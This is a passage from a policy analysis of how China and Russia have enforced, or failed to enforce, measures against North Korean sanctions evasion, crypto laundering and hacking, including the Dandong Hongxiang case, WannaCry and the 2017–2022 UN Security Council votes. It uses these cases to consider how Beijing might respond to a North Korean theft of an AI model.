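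Officials in Liaoning could have done the same years earlier. Two of Ma's companies had offices in the same complex as the North Korean consulate in Dandong, and the group's website advertised its trade with the North. Ignorance therefore probably does not explain why China left her alone until 2016.

### August and September 2016

The order of events matters because people disagree about what moved Beijing. These dates come mainly from Toh (2016), in *U.S. and China Vow Greater Cooperation After North Korean Nuclear Test*, and from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies*:

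- **3 August.** A judge in New Jersey signs a sealed criminal complaint against Ma, her company and three of its executives.
- **August.** American prosecutors visit Beijing twice to tell Chinese officials about the alleged crimes.
- **2 September.** China freezes Ma's stake in her company.
- **9 September.** North Korea carries out its fifth nuclear test.
- **Mid-September.** Liaoning police announce that they are investigating the company for "serious economic crimes".
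- **19 September.** President Obama and China's premier, Li Keqiang, agree to work together more closely on North Korea, including through law-enforcement channels.
- **26 September.** The United States unseals the complaint and sanctions all five defendants.

The American charges concerned dollar payments financed or guaranteed by Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, a North Korean bank that had been under US sanctions since August 2009. Prosecutors said that after the bank was sanctioned, Ma and her colleagues set up front companies in places such as Hong Kong and the Seychelles and used them to make the payments. The American banks that processed the payments never saw the North Korean bank's name. The Justice Department asked a court for the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts, but didn't accuse the banks holding the accounts of wrongdoing. According to freekorea.us' *Treasury sanctions,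 DOJ indicts Chinese for violating N. Korea sanctions*, the case was also the first time that the US Treasury had frozen the assets of Chinese entities for breaking sanctions on North Korea.

Those payments were not obviously a crime in China. The United Nations added Kwangson to its sanctions list only in March 2016, six months after the conduct in the complaint had ended, and China does not enforce American sanctions. Chinese police therefore needed a different basis for their case. The term "economic crimes" was vague enough to cover forbidden exports, smuggling or fraud, and it did not implicate North Korea or its bank. Even so, VOA (2016) called the announcement unusually explicit for Beijing.

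### What made Beijing act

The freeze came a week before the nuclear test on 9 September, so the test can't have caused it, though it may have made the public announcement easier. China had voted for much tougher UN sanctions in March, after North Korea's fourth test, and was already under some pressure to show that it was enforcing them.

The American visits are the most likely immediate cause. An unnamed US law-enforcement official told The New York Times that the visits had compelled China to act and that the prosecutors' information included allegations about nuclear weapons. The official had an interest in claiming credit, but the dates fit this account. As recently as June, China's commerce ministry had given Hongxiang a licence to import oil products, which private companies rarely get.

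The freeze came 24 days before the US sanctions, but after the Americans had made clear that action was coming. Anthony Ruggiero, a former US Treasury official who gives China less credit, got the order wrong when he told the Los Angeles Times that China acted "only after the United States issued sanctions".

Washington's evidence also carried a threat that, if China did nothing, prosecutors might accuse Chinese banks in their next complaint. Congress had passed a law that year to push Beijing into penalising companies that traded with North Korea, and the prosecutors were interested in accounts at Chinese banks. Cheng Xiaohe, of Renmin University in Beijing, told The New York Times that China "has to oblige" when the United States makes concrete allegations. He thought Beijing might use one fairly small company to warn larger ones, such as banks, about doing business with the North.

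That month, Ma was also among 452 members of the Liaoning legislature who lost their seats after investigators found they had bribed their way in, though Toh says she resigned. Either way, her political protection was failing, so Beijing could act against her without upsetting anyone important. Outsiders cannot tell whether China would have moved as fast against a trader whose patrons were still in office.

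The two governments evidently did not need general goodwill to cooperate. They were then quarrelling over an American missile-defence system in South Korea, which Xi raised with Obama when they met in Hangzhou that September. The freeze came the day before that meeting and may have been a small gesture ahead of it.

### What happened to her

By August 2017 Ma had disappeared from public view and her company's headquarters had shut, but at least three subsidiaries were still open: a travel agency, a restaurant and a cargo firm. That November the US barred the Bank of Dandong, in which her company held a stake, from the American financial system.

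China next commented on the case in January 2018, when its State Council Information Office replied to questions from The New York Times. The office said that Ma and others were under investigation for "economic crimes", but that investigators had not yet found evidence of direct involvement in North Korea's nuclear missile development (Myers, 2018). Company records showed that the authorities had frozen and later released the shares of Ma's three colleagues, which suggests that the colleagues no longer faced criminal charges.

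This finding doesn't contradict the American charges, because China provisionally cleared the defendants of something the US complaint did not charge. The complaint accused them of hiding a sanctioned bank's dollar payments, which someone can do without knowing anything about missiles.

In July 2019 an American grand jury indicted the same four people and the company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and Chinese Company Indicted for Conspiracy*. The most serious charges carry up to 20 years in prison. None of the four is known to have appeared in an American court, and no Chinese trial or sentence is publicly known. China broke up the main business of an important supplier to North Korea but apparently punished no one publicly.

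### How stolen coins become cash

Hackers who steal cryptocurrency still need ordinary money for most purchases, but the large exchanges ask customers to identify themselves. The thieves therefore first hide where the coins came from. They swap coins that an issuer can freeze for ones that nobody can, move them between blockchains through services called bridges, and often mix them with other people's coins. Eventually they pass the coins to an over-the-counter (OTC) trader, who trades directly with customers instead of through an exchange.

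The trader needs buyers, and China has many. Chinese citizens can normally change only $50,000 a year into foreign currency, so people who want to move more go to underground banks, unlicensed businesses that take a payment in one country and arrange a matching payment in another.

Suppose North Korea has $1 million in stolen coins and a factory owner in Shenyang wants $1 million outside China. A broker sends the coins to the factory owner's account abroad. The factory owner pays about 7 million yuan into Chinese bank accounts that the broker controls. The broker keeps a fee and uses the rest to pay North Korea's suppliers. No money has crossed the border through a bank, and the factory owner may not know whose coins he bought.

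The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Actors Facilitating Illicit DPRK Financial Activity* (2023) describes the last stage of one network's money laundering. A North Korean banker, Sim Hyon Sop, told over-the-counter cryptocurrency traders to pay front companies with the proceeds of stolen coins. The front companies then bought goods for the North Korean government, such as tobacco and communications devices.

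Chinese police can search the bank accounts that the yuan pass through, even though the coins may have moved through thousands of addresses with no names attached. Somebody opened those accounts, even if the names on them are borrowed.

### The brokers the United States has named

In March 2020, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, with laundering more than $100 million in cryptocurrency between December 2017 and April 2019. Most of it came from thefts at exchanges, including one in 2018 in which North Korean hackers took nearly $250 million. According to The Next Web's *US charges Chinese pair for laundering $100M in stolen crypto* (2020), the two men turned $34 million into yuan through bank accounts. Some of the laundered money paid for equipment and services that the hackers used in further attacks on financial companies, according to the U.S. Department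 of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Laundering Over $100 Million in Cryptocurrency*.

The department also asked a court for the contents of 113 cryptocurrency accounts and addresses, and the Treasury sanctioned both men. In its announcement, the department thanked the South Korean police for their help but mentioned no Chinese agency. There is no known public account of China arresting or charging either man.

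The next case, in April 2023, involved Wu Huihui, a trader in China, and Cheng Hung Man, a trader in Hong Kong. The U.S. Treasury said that Wu had converted millions of dollars in stolen cryptocurrency for North Korean hackers in 2021, and that Cheng had used front companies to evade banks' checks. A federal grand jury indicted both men along with Sim, the banker. The Record reports that Sim's alleged partners also used front companies in Hong Kong to buy goods for North Korea. No arrests in the case by Chinese or Hong Kong authorities are publicly known.

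Sim worked for Kwangson, the bank Ma had allegedly helped, and had recently moved to Dandong. The bank had been under UN sanctions for seven years by then, and since November 2016 the Security Council had required countries to expel anyone working for a North Korean bank. Kwangson evidently still had a presence in Dandong even after Ma's company was closed.

China is not known to have prosecuted anyone in two later cases that led to American sanctions. In December 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Lu Huaying and Zhang Jian, two Chinese citizens in the United Arab Emirates, for laundering money through Sim's network. In January 2025 it sanctioned Liaoning China Trade Industry, a Chinese company that it said had shipped computers and graphics cards to a North Korean military department involved in IT work. Graphics cards can also run AI models, though there is no public evidence that these were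 powerful enough for a frontier model.

China could not have extradited Tian, Li or Wu, because its law forbids handing over its own citizens. It also has no extradition treaty with the United States. Hong Kong had a separate agreement, but both sides suspended it in 2020. China could still try its citizens itself, since laundering stolen property is also a crime under Chinese law.

One Chinese man has gone to prison for helping North Korea, but only after he left China. Australian police arrested Jin Guanghua in March 2023 as he was about to fly to China. Willkie's *Chinese national pleads guilty for role in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he pleaded guilty in Washington over a scheme to sell tobacco to North Korea and received a 48-month sentence, with credit for time served. The United States is to deport him to China after his sentence.

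Less is known about who cashed out the largest thefts. The Bybit thieves converted most of their coins into Bitcoin within weeks. German police later seized a swap service, eXch, which investigators believe had handled some of the money. *Binance Hit by Record $6.3 Billion Hack* reports analysts' forecast that the thieves in that case would also use bridges, swap services and OTC brokers. No Chinese arrest over either theft is publicly known, but by the end of November 2026 only a month had passed since the Binance theft, too soon for the lack of arrests to mean much.

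### Beijing's answer to the sanctions

China accepts sanctions the Security Council has approved but rejects those Washington adds on its own. About a week before the Hongxiang sanctions, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Japanese counterpart that China opposed "unhelpful" unilateral measures against North Korea.

China's usual complaint is about "long-arm jurisdiction", the United States applying its own law to people abroad who have little connection with it. In Ma's case, much of the connection was that dollar payments between foreign companies had passed through American banks, including a processing centre in Newark, New Jersey. The complaint is not just an excuse, since the European Union has also long objected to American sanctions that reach its companies in this way.

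Beijing repeated the complaint in September 2018, when the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese technology firm, its North Korean chief executive and a Russian sister company for moving money to North Korea. The foreign ministry's Geng Shuang said China resolutely opposed unilateral sanctions and had protested to Washington, according to RT's *Beijing opposes US unilateral sanctions over funds for N. Korea* (2018).

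The firm was Yanbian Silverstar, which employed hidden IT workers. Geng did not say, when he objected, whether it had broken Chinese law or UN rules. Its chief executive was a North Korean earning money in China, so the Security Council's 2017 resolution required him to go home by the end of 2019, regardless of the US position on him. Silverstar and its Russian sister company were the two companies in the December 2024 indictment of 14 North Koreans. American prosecutors said the scheme had continued until 2023. If they are right, Silverstar kept operating for more than four years after the United States publicly identified it.

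China can protest US sanctions while investigating the same case itself. Geng also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction" the day after the Hongxiang sanctions, while Liaoning police were investigating Ma. A Chinese protest after an AI theft would therefore not prove that China was refusing to help.

### What Chinese police can do

Since 2023 China has run a large campaign against online fraud. Much of it has targeted families who ran guarded compounds in Kokang, a part of Myanmar near the Chinese border, where workers cheated people in China by phone and online. In September 2025, a Chinese court sentenced 39 members of the Ming family's group, 11 of them to death (Caixin Global's *China sentences 11 to death in cross border crime ring case* (2025)). China executed the 11 in January 2026. JURIST's *China executes 11 gang members linked to Myanmar scam compounds* (2026) reports that the group's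 fraud involved 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, and that its violence killed 14 Chinese citizens.

China has gotten suspects out of a foreign war zone, which is harder than finding a currency trader in a Chinese city. In November 2023, the Ministry of Public Security told police in Shenzhen, far from Kokang, to handle the case of another family, whose gambling and fraud involved more than 29 billion yuan, according to China Daily (2025). China Daily also reports that Myanmar handed over more than 920 Chinese suspects in a single operation in 2025.

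But Chinese courts say both families had been defrauding people since 2015, which means Beijing took about eight years to act in force, even when the victims were Chinese.

Chinese police also pursue the kind of business that launders North Korea's cryptocurrency. In May 2024 police in Chengdu announced that they had broken up an underground bank that used Tether to move 13.8 billion yuan, about $1.9 billion, and arrested 193 suspects in 26 provinces. The same month, police in Jilin, a province on the North Korean border, announced a smaller case in which suspects had used cryptocurrency to exchange yuan for South Korean won. Neither case had a known link to North Korea. Beijing has its own reason to make these arrests, since underground banks help people move money out of the country.

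| Case | Trigger | Evidence given to China | Known Chinese action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dandong Hongxiang, 2016 | Two visits by US prosecutors, then sanctions | Yes, in person and before the charges became public | Froze assets, announced an investigation | Main business closed; no known trial |
| Yanbian Silverstar, 2018 | US sanctions | Unknown | Protest to Washington | Scheme allegedly continued until 2023 |
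| Tian and Li, 2020 | US indictment and sanctions | Unknown beyond the published charges | None | No known arrest |
| Wu, Cheng and Sim, 2023 | US indictment and sanctions | Unknown beyond the published charges | None | No known arrest |
| Lu and Zhang, 2024 | US sanctions | Unknown | None | Both were in the UAE; no known arrest |
| Bybit and Binance launderers, 2025–26 | FBI accusations against North Korea | Lists of addresses, published for everyone | None | Brokers mostly unidentified |
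| Kokang fraud families, from 2023 | Crimes against Chinese citizens | China gathered its own | Arrests and trials | Long sentences and executions |

### Why China acted in one case and apparently not in the others

Weak enforcement capacity can't explain much about China's handling of suspects whom the United States has named. The US announcement about Tian and Li even gave their names in Chinese characters. Capacity may matter more for unidentified brokers, because China has a great many small traders and each bank sees only part of their activity. In November 2016, two months after the Hongxiang announcement, China's police ministry set up five specialist units for financial crime, including one in Liaoning, according to Fortune (2016). But it set them up with the securities regulator, so they may have had little time for cases involving North Korean money.

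Corruption probably helped Ma for years. She had bought her seat in the legislature, and her driver believed that she had a special connection with the government. The problem may go beyond individual bribes. RUSI (2021), a London defence think tank, found that Chinese nationals were critical to running North Korea's illicit shipping fleet and that parts of the networks might have ties to the Chinese state. An official in Dandong whose colleagues profit from the trade has good reason not to investigate it closely. But in 2016 Beijing overrode whatever protection Ma had, and there is no evidence that Tian, Li or Wu had protectors.

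Poor evidence is a better explanation for China's inaction against the brokers. American prosecutors took the Hongxiang case to Beijing before they announced it, but there is no public sign that they did the same with the brokers. China may have done nothing because nobody gave it usable evidence or a chance to act first. However, China left Yu Pu Ung, the North Korean banker in Shenyang, in business after a foreign government had told it where to find him. Good evidence may therefore be necessary for China to act, but it is apparently not enough.

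China may also have acted without outsiders knowing. The later stages of the Hongxiang investigation became public only because a newspaper asked about them. Some of the people arrested in Chengdu or elsewhere could have handled North Korean coins, and Chinese police would have had little reason to mention it. The American cases are also a biased sample, because prosecutors often unseal charges against people abroad when they see little chance of an arrest. A broker whom China had quietly jailed might therefore never appear on an American list.

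This bias could make China's record look considerably worse than it is, but some of the cases are still informative. Later evidence shows Sim, Silverstar and Yu still in China or still making money after the United States or its partners had identified them or the organisations behind them, so it is very unlikely that China had quietly dealt with them.

The remaining explanation is political choice, or selective enforcement, in which China acts against some violators and spares others according to its needs at the time. This fits the cases best. China acted forcefully against the fraud families, who were hurting Chinese citizens, and fairly quickly against Ma, when its banks were at risk and she had few allies left. It took little visible action against the brokers, whose victims were foreign and whose arrest would have annoyed Pyongyang. But almost any outcome can be attributed to politics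 afterwards. A better test would be for Washington to give Beijing strong evidence against a broker in private, without threats. If China then arrested him, that would suggest it had not acted earlier mainly because the evidence was poor.

A Chinese company that hosted a stolen AI model would resemble Hongxiang more than the brokers. It would have premises, bank accounts and probably other foreign customers, so American pressure could hurt it and embarrass its bank. A broker selling the file might have only a messaging account and a disk. Washington should give Beijing the company's name before announcing anything, and let Chinese police describe the offence however they like. But in 2016, up to a month passed between the first American visit and the freeze on Ma's shares, which would be too slow after an AI theft.

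## Did WannaCry's damage in China and Russia change their conduct?

China went after the fraud families in Kokang because they were robbing and killing Chinese citizens. People who expect China to help against a stolen AI model often assume it would act for the same reason. They argue that once North Korean hackers damage Chinese banks or hospitals, Beijing will lose more by shielding the hackers than by stopping them. The best available test of this argument is WannaCry, the malware that locked computers around the world in May 2017. The United States later blamed North Korea for it, and China and Russia were among the countries with the most infections.

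### How WannaCry spread

WannaCry was both ransomware and a worm. Ransomware encrypts the files on a victim's computer and demands payment to unlock them, in this case $300 to $600 in Bitcoin. A worm copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone having to open an attachment. WannaCry scanned addresses on the victim's own network and random ones elsewhere on the internet, and installed itself on any Windows computer with a particular unpatched flaw in its file-sharing software. Each newly infected computer then began scanning too.

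The attackers couldn't control which countries WannaCry reached. But they had written or machine-translated ransom notes in 28 languages, including Chinese and Russian, so they presumably expected some victims in China and Russia and released it anyway.

The worst of WannaCry was over within days. On the first day, the researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed an unregistered web address in the code and registered it for about $10. WannaCry checked for that address and stopped on any computer that could reach it.

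### The damage in China, Russia and Britain

The most quoted Chinese figure is from the security company Qihoo 360, which counted 29,372 infected institutions by the evening of Saturday 13 May, including government offices, universities and hospitals, according to *Ransomware hits 'hundreds of thousands' of China PCs* (2017). That is probably too high. Caixin Global's *‘WannaCry’ Ransomware Hijacks China’s Schools, Government Agencies* (2017) describes Qihoo's data as nearly 30,000 internet addresses, and puts the number of schools, hospitals and government agencies affected at just over 10,000. Fox Business' *The Latest*, citing Xinhua, gives 4,341 educational institutions, "about 15 percent" of the addresses attacked. Since 4,341 is 14.8 per cent of 29,372, Qihoo seems to have counted addresses rather than institutions, and a large university can have many addresses.

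The Jakarta Post's *Ransomware hits hundreds of thousands of China PCs* (2017) reports that PetroChina, the state oil company, disconnected its filling stations' networks for 12 hours after its online payments failed, and drivers had to pay cash. This affected about 20,000 stations, according to He and Zhao's *30,000 Chinese organizations and government depts. hit by 'WannaCry'* (2017). At Southwest University, students couldn't pay with their cards.

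Russia's Interior Ministry said the malware had infected about 1,000 of its computers, less than 1 per cent of the total. The telephone company MegaFon had to switch off parts of its network to contain the infection, which interrupted its call centres (*Russia's interior ministry says computers hit by 'virus attack'* (2017)). The state railways, the post office and a few banks also reported infections, according to Daily Sabah (2017).

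Estimates of Russia's share of the infections fell from 60 per cent to 20 per cent within days, but the estimated number of Russian infections fell much less because the estimated total rose. The security firm Avast's early figure, in Fortune (2017), was 60 per cent of 126,000 infections, or about 76,000. The later estimate, in Daily Sabah, was 20 per cent of 300,000, or 60,000.

Britain had fewer infections than Russia but more serious ones. The National Health Service (NHS) at first reported 16 affected organisations (Snopes, 2017). Britain's National Audit Office later found that WannaCry had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and infected 595 doctors' practices. The NHS estimated that it had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. There is no known account of comparable harm to patients in China or Russia. However, Qihoo's count included hospitals, and neither government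 is known to have published an inquiry like Britain's.

### What the two governments did afterwards

China's known response was domestic. It issued a nationwide security alert on 15 May, and specialists criticised the poor defences of its universities (Radio Free Asia's *China Issues Cybersecurity Alert as Ransomware Attack Highlights Security Loopholes*). There is no public sign that China expelled a North Korean hacker, closed a front company or restricted North Korea's internet connection because of WannaCry. China and Russia voted for tougher UN sanctions later that year, but in response to missile and nuclear tests. Beijing may have complained to Pyongyang in private, but outsiders would probably not know if it had.

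Less than five months after the outbreak, the Russian company TransTeleCom gave North Korea a second internet route. Andrei Soldatov, a Russian journalist who writes about the security services, inferred from the company's ties to the Russian state that the government had backed the connection, according to The Spokesman-Review's *North Korea appears to have new Internet connection*.

In Russia's defence, Washington had not yet formally accused North Korea, and TransTeleCom cited an agreement from 2009. But suspicion of North Korea was already public, because on 15 May the Russian security firm Kaspersky had pointed out that an early version of WannaCry shared code with Lazarus Group malware. TransTeleCom then kept the route open after the formal accusation in December. The harm WannaCry did in Russia didn't persuade Moscow to isolate North Korea's hackers.

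The countries that did blame North Korea were also slow to punish it. The United States brought its first charges in September 2018, and the European Union sanctioned Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company, in July 2020, partly over WannaCry. By then, Western governments had few ties with North Korea left to cut. China and Russia still hosted North Korean workers and provided the country's internet links, so their inaction is better evidence of what they wanted.

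### Putin's argument about the American tool

Putin blamed American intelligence services for the outbreak, relying on a blog post by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, which said that the NSA had developed the code the attackers were using. Putin called such code a "genie let out of a bottle" that could harm its creators, NDTV reports.

He had a point, because the NSA had found the Windows flaw and kept it secret to use it for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, a month before WannaCry. When a government hides a software flaw, it leaves everyone who uses the software exposed, including its own hospitals. Smith himself compared the leak to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

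The NSA's carelessness doesn't excuse whoever built the worm. The attackers took a published tool, attached ransomware to it and released it. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so victims' delays in installing it added to the damage. Smith, whose post Putin had used, evidently saw no contradiction in blaming both the NSA and North Korea. He told the British broadcaster ITV that October that North Korea had caused WannaCry with tools stolen from the NSA.

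Putin also said that WannaCry had done no significant damage to Russian institutions, including banks and healthcare (Daily Mirror (2017)). He may have been playing it down. Interfax's *WannaCry, NotPetya, Badrabbit ransomware hit about 100 countries in 2017* reports that a Russian cybersecurity official, Nikolai Murashov, later said ransomware had affected some of the country's critical infrastructure that year. However, Murashov was also counting two later outbreaks, including NotPetya, malware that the United States and Britain blame on Russian military intelligence. NotPetya spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and also struck the Russian oil company Rosneft. If that attribution is right, part of the Russian state was willing to risk damage to Russian companies only six weeks after WannaCry, and there is little reason to expect the same government to punish North Korea for doing so.

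### If a stolen model did the damage

Damage from a cyberattack would change how China treats North Korea only if Beijing believed North Korea was responsible and found pressing Pyongyang more useful than repairing its own systems. WannaCry was a weak test of both conditions. Washington took seven months to formally accuse North Korea, and anyone could stop the worm by installing an existing update. By the time of the accusation, China had little left to gain from confronting Pyongyang.

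If an American model were stolen, Beijing could repeat Putin's argument about WannaCry almost word for word, because an American company would have built the model and failed to guard it. The argument might be even more persuasive than in 2017, because American developers deny Chinese companies access to their strongest models, which those companies could use to find flaws in their own software. China could still press Pyongyang in private while blaming Washington in public.

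Uncertainty about who was responsible would probably recur too. The developer might know within days that North Korea had copied its weights, but investigators of a later attack on a Chinese bank would still have to connect the attack to that copy. Malware doesn't normally show which model helped to write it, and the attacker could have used a free Chinese model instead. Proof of the theft would therefore not prove that North Korea had carried out the attack.

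Accidental harm is likely only if the hackers use the model to make malware that spreads by itself, as WannaCry did. In a robbery or a spying operation, they choose the victim and can avoid Chinese companies.

WannaCry's short duration is the feature least likely to recur in attacks that use a stolen AI model. Hutchins's web address stopped the malware, but nobody could switch off a stolen model that way. North Korea could use the model to find another flaw, perhaps one with no repair available, and attack again. China would have a much stronger reason to go after the thieves, because fixing its own computers after each attack would not end the problem. WannaCry therefore offers little evidence about how China would respond to repeated, serious attacks, though it does suggest that one short outbreak wouldn't be enough to change China's conduct.

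### North Korean spying on Russia

Espionage is in some respects a better test than WannaCry, because spies choose their targets and the cases below involve no leaked American cyberweapon. The best-documented Russian case is NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a company near Moscow that makes missiles and military satellites. Hackers were in its network from late 2021 until May 2022, according to *North Korean hackers breached top Russian missile maker* (2023), a Reuters report carried by FBC News.

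The intrusion came to light when one of the company's IT staff, while investigating it, uploaded evidence to a private portal for security researchers and accidentally included a large collection of internal emails. In *Comrades in Arms*, Hegel and Milenkoski reported finding evidence of two North Korean operations in the material. A group called ScarCruft controlled the email server, and someone had installed a Lazarus Group backdoor, a program that gives hackers continuing access, on the internal network. Two outside experts confirmed that the emails were real by checking their cryptographic signatures.

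The company's staff noticed the intrusion about a week before Russia vetoed new UN sanctions on North Korea in May 2022. The emails show staff puzzling over unknown servers and a suspicious file, and Hegel and Milenkoski say the company hadn't grasped how large the intrusion was. There is no sign that anyone in Moscow knew at the time that North Korea was responsible, so the veto doesn't show that Russia protected a country it had caught spying.

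Moscow almost certainly knew of the accusation by August 2023, because Reuters had asked both the company and the Russian embassy in Washington about it. Neither replied. Five weeks later Putin received Kim Jong Un at a Russian spaceport and indicated that Russia would help North Korea build satellites, which the company also makes. It is unclear whether Russia complained privately or tightened its defences. In public the two countries grew closer, probably because Russia needed North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine more than it needed to punish North Korea for spying.

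Russia may also have judged that it had lost little. Reuters could not establish whether the hackers took any data. Markus Schiller, a missile expert, told Reuters that the idea of North Korea quickly copying a hypersonic missile from stolen plans was "movie stuff", because building one takes much more than drawings. A stolen AI model, unlike missile plans, is a finished product.

Satter's *North Korea hackers going after Russian targets, Microsoft says* reports Microsoft's September 2023 claim that North Korean hackers had also breached a Russian aerospace research institute that March and targeted Russian diplomats. Microsoft named no victims and published little evidence. The claim is plausible because Microsoft's *Digital threats from East Asia increase in breadth and effectiveness* lists learning from other countries' military capabilities among the main aims of North Korean hacking.

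### North Korean spying on China

In 2021 North Korean hackers apparently tried to steal hacking techniques from Chinese security researchers, The Daily Beast reports. Such techniques are quite close to a frontier model's most dangerous ability. The security firm CrowdStrike found that the hackers had sent the researchers booby-trapped files containing material from China's Ministry of Public Security. The Council on Foreign Relations' entry *Targeting of Chinese cybersecurity researchers* (2021) lists the Chinese government's reaction as "Unknown".

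China's reported arrest of a North Korean IT worker in spring 2025 is the clearest sign that it will act when it is the victim. According to South Korea's Yonhap News Agency, the man had stolen Chinese drone technology in Shenyang. An organisation under the Munitions Industry Department, which runs North Korea's weapons production, had sent him to China with other IT workers (OODA Loop's *China’s Arrest of North Korea Spy Reveals Cracks in Xi-Kim Alliance*). CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* treats the case as a sign that such workers are moving beyond software jobs to stealing defence secrets.

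China never confirmed the arrest. When Yonhap asked about it, a foreign ministry spokesperson called the two countries "friendly neighbors" with normal exchanges of people and didn't deny the details. Several Chinese websites carried the story, and some later deleted it. Linggong Kong, a doctoral student at Auburn University, argues in Asia Times that the authorities' tolerance of the story implied some official approval. He reads the arrest as a sign of Chinese irritation because the news came a day after North Korea confirmed it had sent troops to fight for Russia.

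The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Kong dates the arrest to late April, but the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team puts it in March, well before the announcement about the troops. If the team is right, irritation over Russia might explain why somebody leaked the story but not why police arrested the man. The simpler explanation for the arrest is that he had stolen Chinese secrets.

North Korea reportedly recalled IT staff from China after the arrest, but only briefly. The new teams that Daily NK's source described in Dandong arrived in late August, and the source expected them to hack and steal cryptocurrency as well (The Insider's *North Korea sends 100 IT specialists to China for first time*). If these reports are accurate, China admitted dozens of North Koreans who were likely to steal from others, even after punishing one for stealing from China.

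China could treat a stolen American model the same way, by arresting anyone who used it against Chinese targets and telling Pyongyang to keep its hackers away from those targets. North Korea could comply fairly easily. For years, Russian-speaking ransomware gangs have written malware that shuts down when it finds a Russian keyboard setting, which helps them avoid trouble with the Russian police. An arrangement like that would protect China but not a bank in Seoul or New York.

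## How agreement on North Korea in the Security Council was built and lost

An arrangement that protected only China would leave everyone else exposed, so for wider protection Washington would need China and Russia to agree on measures against North Korea. In 2017 both voted three times in the UN Security Council for sanctions that banned most of North Korea's exports. But in 2022 they vetoed a smaller package, which would also have put the Lazarus Group on the UN sanctions list.

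### Three unanimous votes in 2017

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2371, 5 August | Two long-range missile tests in July | Banned exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood, and new joint ventures |
| 2375, 11 September | North Korea's sixth nuclear test | Banned textile exports and new work permits; limited refined petroleum sales to 2 million barrels a year |
| 2397, 22 December | A long-range missile test in November | Cut the refined petroleum limit to 500,000 barrels; ordered North Korean workers home |

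The August bans replaced looser rules that had let North Korea sell limited amounts of coal and iron to support its people's livelihood, according to UN News' *UN Security Council toughens sanctions on DPR Korea over ballistic missile launches*. The bans were meant to cut the country's $3 billion in yearly export income by a third, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *UN security council adopts sanctions banning imports* (2017). Japan's ambassador expected the September textile ban to cost North Korea another $800 million. US ambassador Nikki Haley said the sanctions now covered 90 per cent of North Korean exports, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017).

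China and Russia resisted some of what Washington proposed. An early American draft of the September resolution included a complete oil embargo and a freeze on Kim Jong Un's assets, but both were dropped. Reuters' *South Korea weighs support for tougher sanctions on North* (2017) reports that a last-minute change to the December resolution gave countries 24 months instead of 12 to send North Korean workers home. The resolution also capped crude oil supplies at 4 million barrels a year, which CGTN's *UN adopts resolution to tighten sanctions against DPRK* describes as the existing level. China therefore kept supplying the crude that North Korea's economy needed most.

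### Why China and Russia agreed

China could not overlook the nuclear test on 3 September. Chinese seismologists measured it at magnitude 6.3, people in Chinese border towns felt the ground shake, and Xi was hosting foreign leaders in Xiamen that day. China's foreign ministry "strongly condemned" the test. China didn't ask Washington for evidence, because it had its own measurements and North Korea had announced the test.

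Fear of war probably mattered as much. In August Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and on the night of the September vote Haley told the Council that if the North didn't stop, "we will act to stop it ourselves". China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, hoped that the United States would not try to change or collapse the North Korean government, hurry reunification or send troops north of the 38th parallel. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained that the sponsors were reluctant to reaffirm these "four nos". China and Russia both seem to have seen sanctions as a way to give the United States an alternative to attacking.

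Washington also offered incentives and made threats. Trump had tweeted in April that China would get a far better trade deal if it solved the North Korean problem. The day after the September vote, his Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that if China didn't follow the sanctions, the United States would shut it out of the dollar system.

The three powers could agree on North Korea even when they were on bad terms. On 2 August, three days before the first vote, Trump signed a law that tightened American sanctions on Russia, and Putin had just ordered Washington to cut hundreds of staff from its missions in Russia. Russia still voted for the resolution. It bought little from North Korea then, so the sanctions hardly affected it apart from the limits on North Korean workers.

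### How far China complied

Chinese customs figures suggest that China obeyed most of the export bans at first. Its recorded imports from North Korea fell 88 per cent, from about $1.7 billion in 2017 to about $210 million in 2018. Its exports to the North, many of which remained legal, fell by a third to about $2.2 billion. Both declines came before the pandemic, when North Korea closed its borders in 2020.

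But customs figures leave out smuggling. In July 2018 the United States told the Council's sanctions committee that tankers had made at least 89 illicit fuel deliveries to North Korea in five months. China and Russia asked for more evidence and held up an American request to halt further sales. In 2020 the UN Panel of Experts cited one government's estimate that North Korea had exported $370 million of coal between January and August 2019, most of it transferred to Chinese barges at sea. If that is right, the illicit coal exported in those eight months was worth more than all the imports from North Korea that China recorded in 2018.

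By the summer of 2018, Trump had met Kim in Singapore, the danger of war had receded, and Kim had repaired his relations with Xi. The timing suggests that China's enforcement depended partly on how dangerous the situation looked, although smugglers would have needed time to find new routes anyway.

### The veto of May 2022

After November 2017, North Korea launched no long-range missiles until 24 March 2022. In Resolution 2397, the Council had committed to further restricting the country's petroleum imports if it launched another, and the United States proposed lowering the limits on both crude oil and refined petroleum.

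Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, describes the negotiations in *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday's Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022). The United States reduced its proposed oil cut from 50 per cent to 25 per cent after several members worried about its effect on ordinary people. China and Russia rejected the draft at the first meeting and apparently skipped the last. They wanted a presidential statement, which requires the agreement of all 15 members and imposes no sanctions, but they never circulated one.

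On 26 May 2022, the day after another long-range missile launch, China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution to impose new sanctions on North Korea. The other 13 members voted in favour. It was the Council's first split over North Korea since it began imposing sanctions on the country in 2006, according to DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022).

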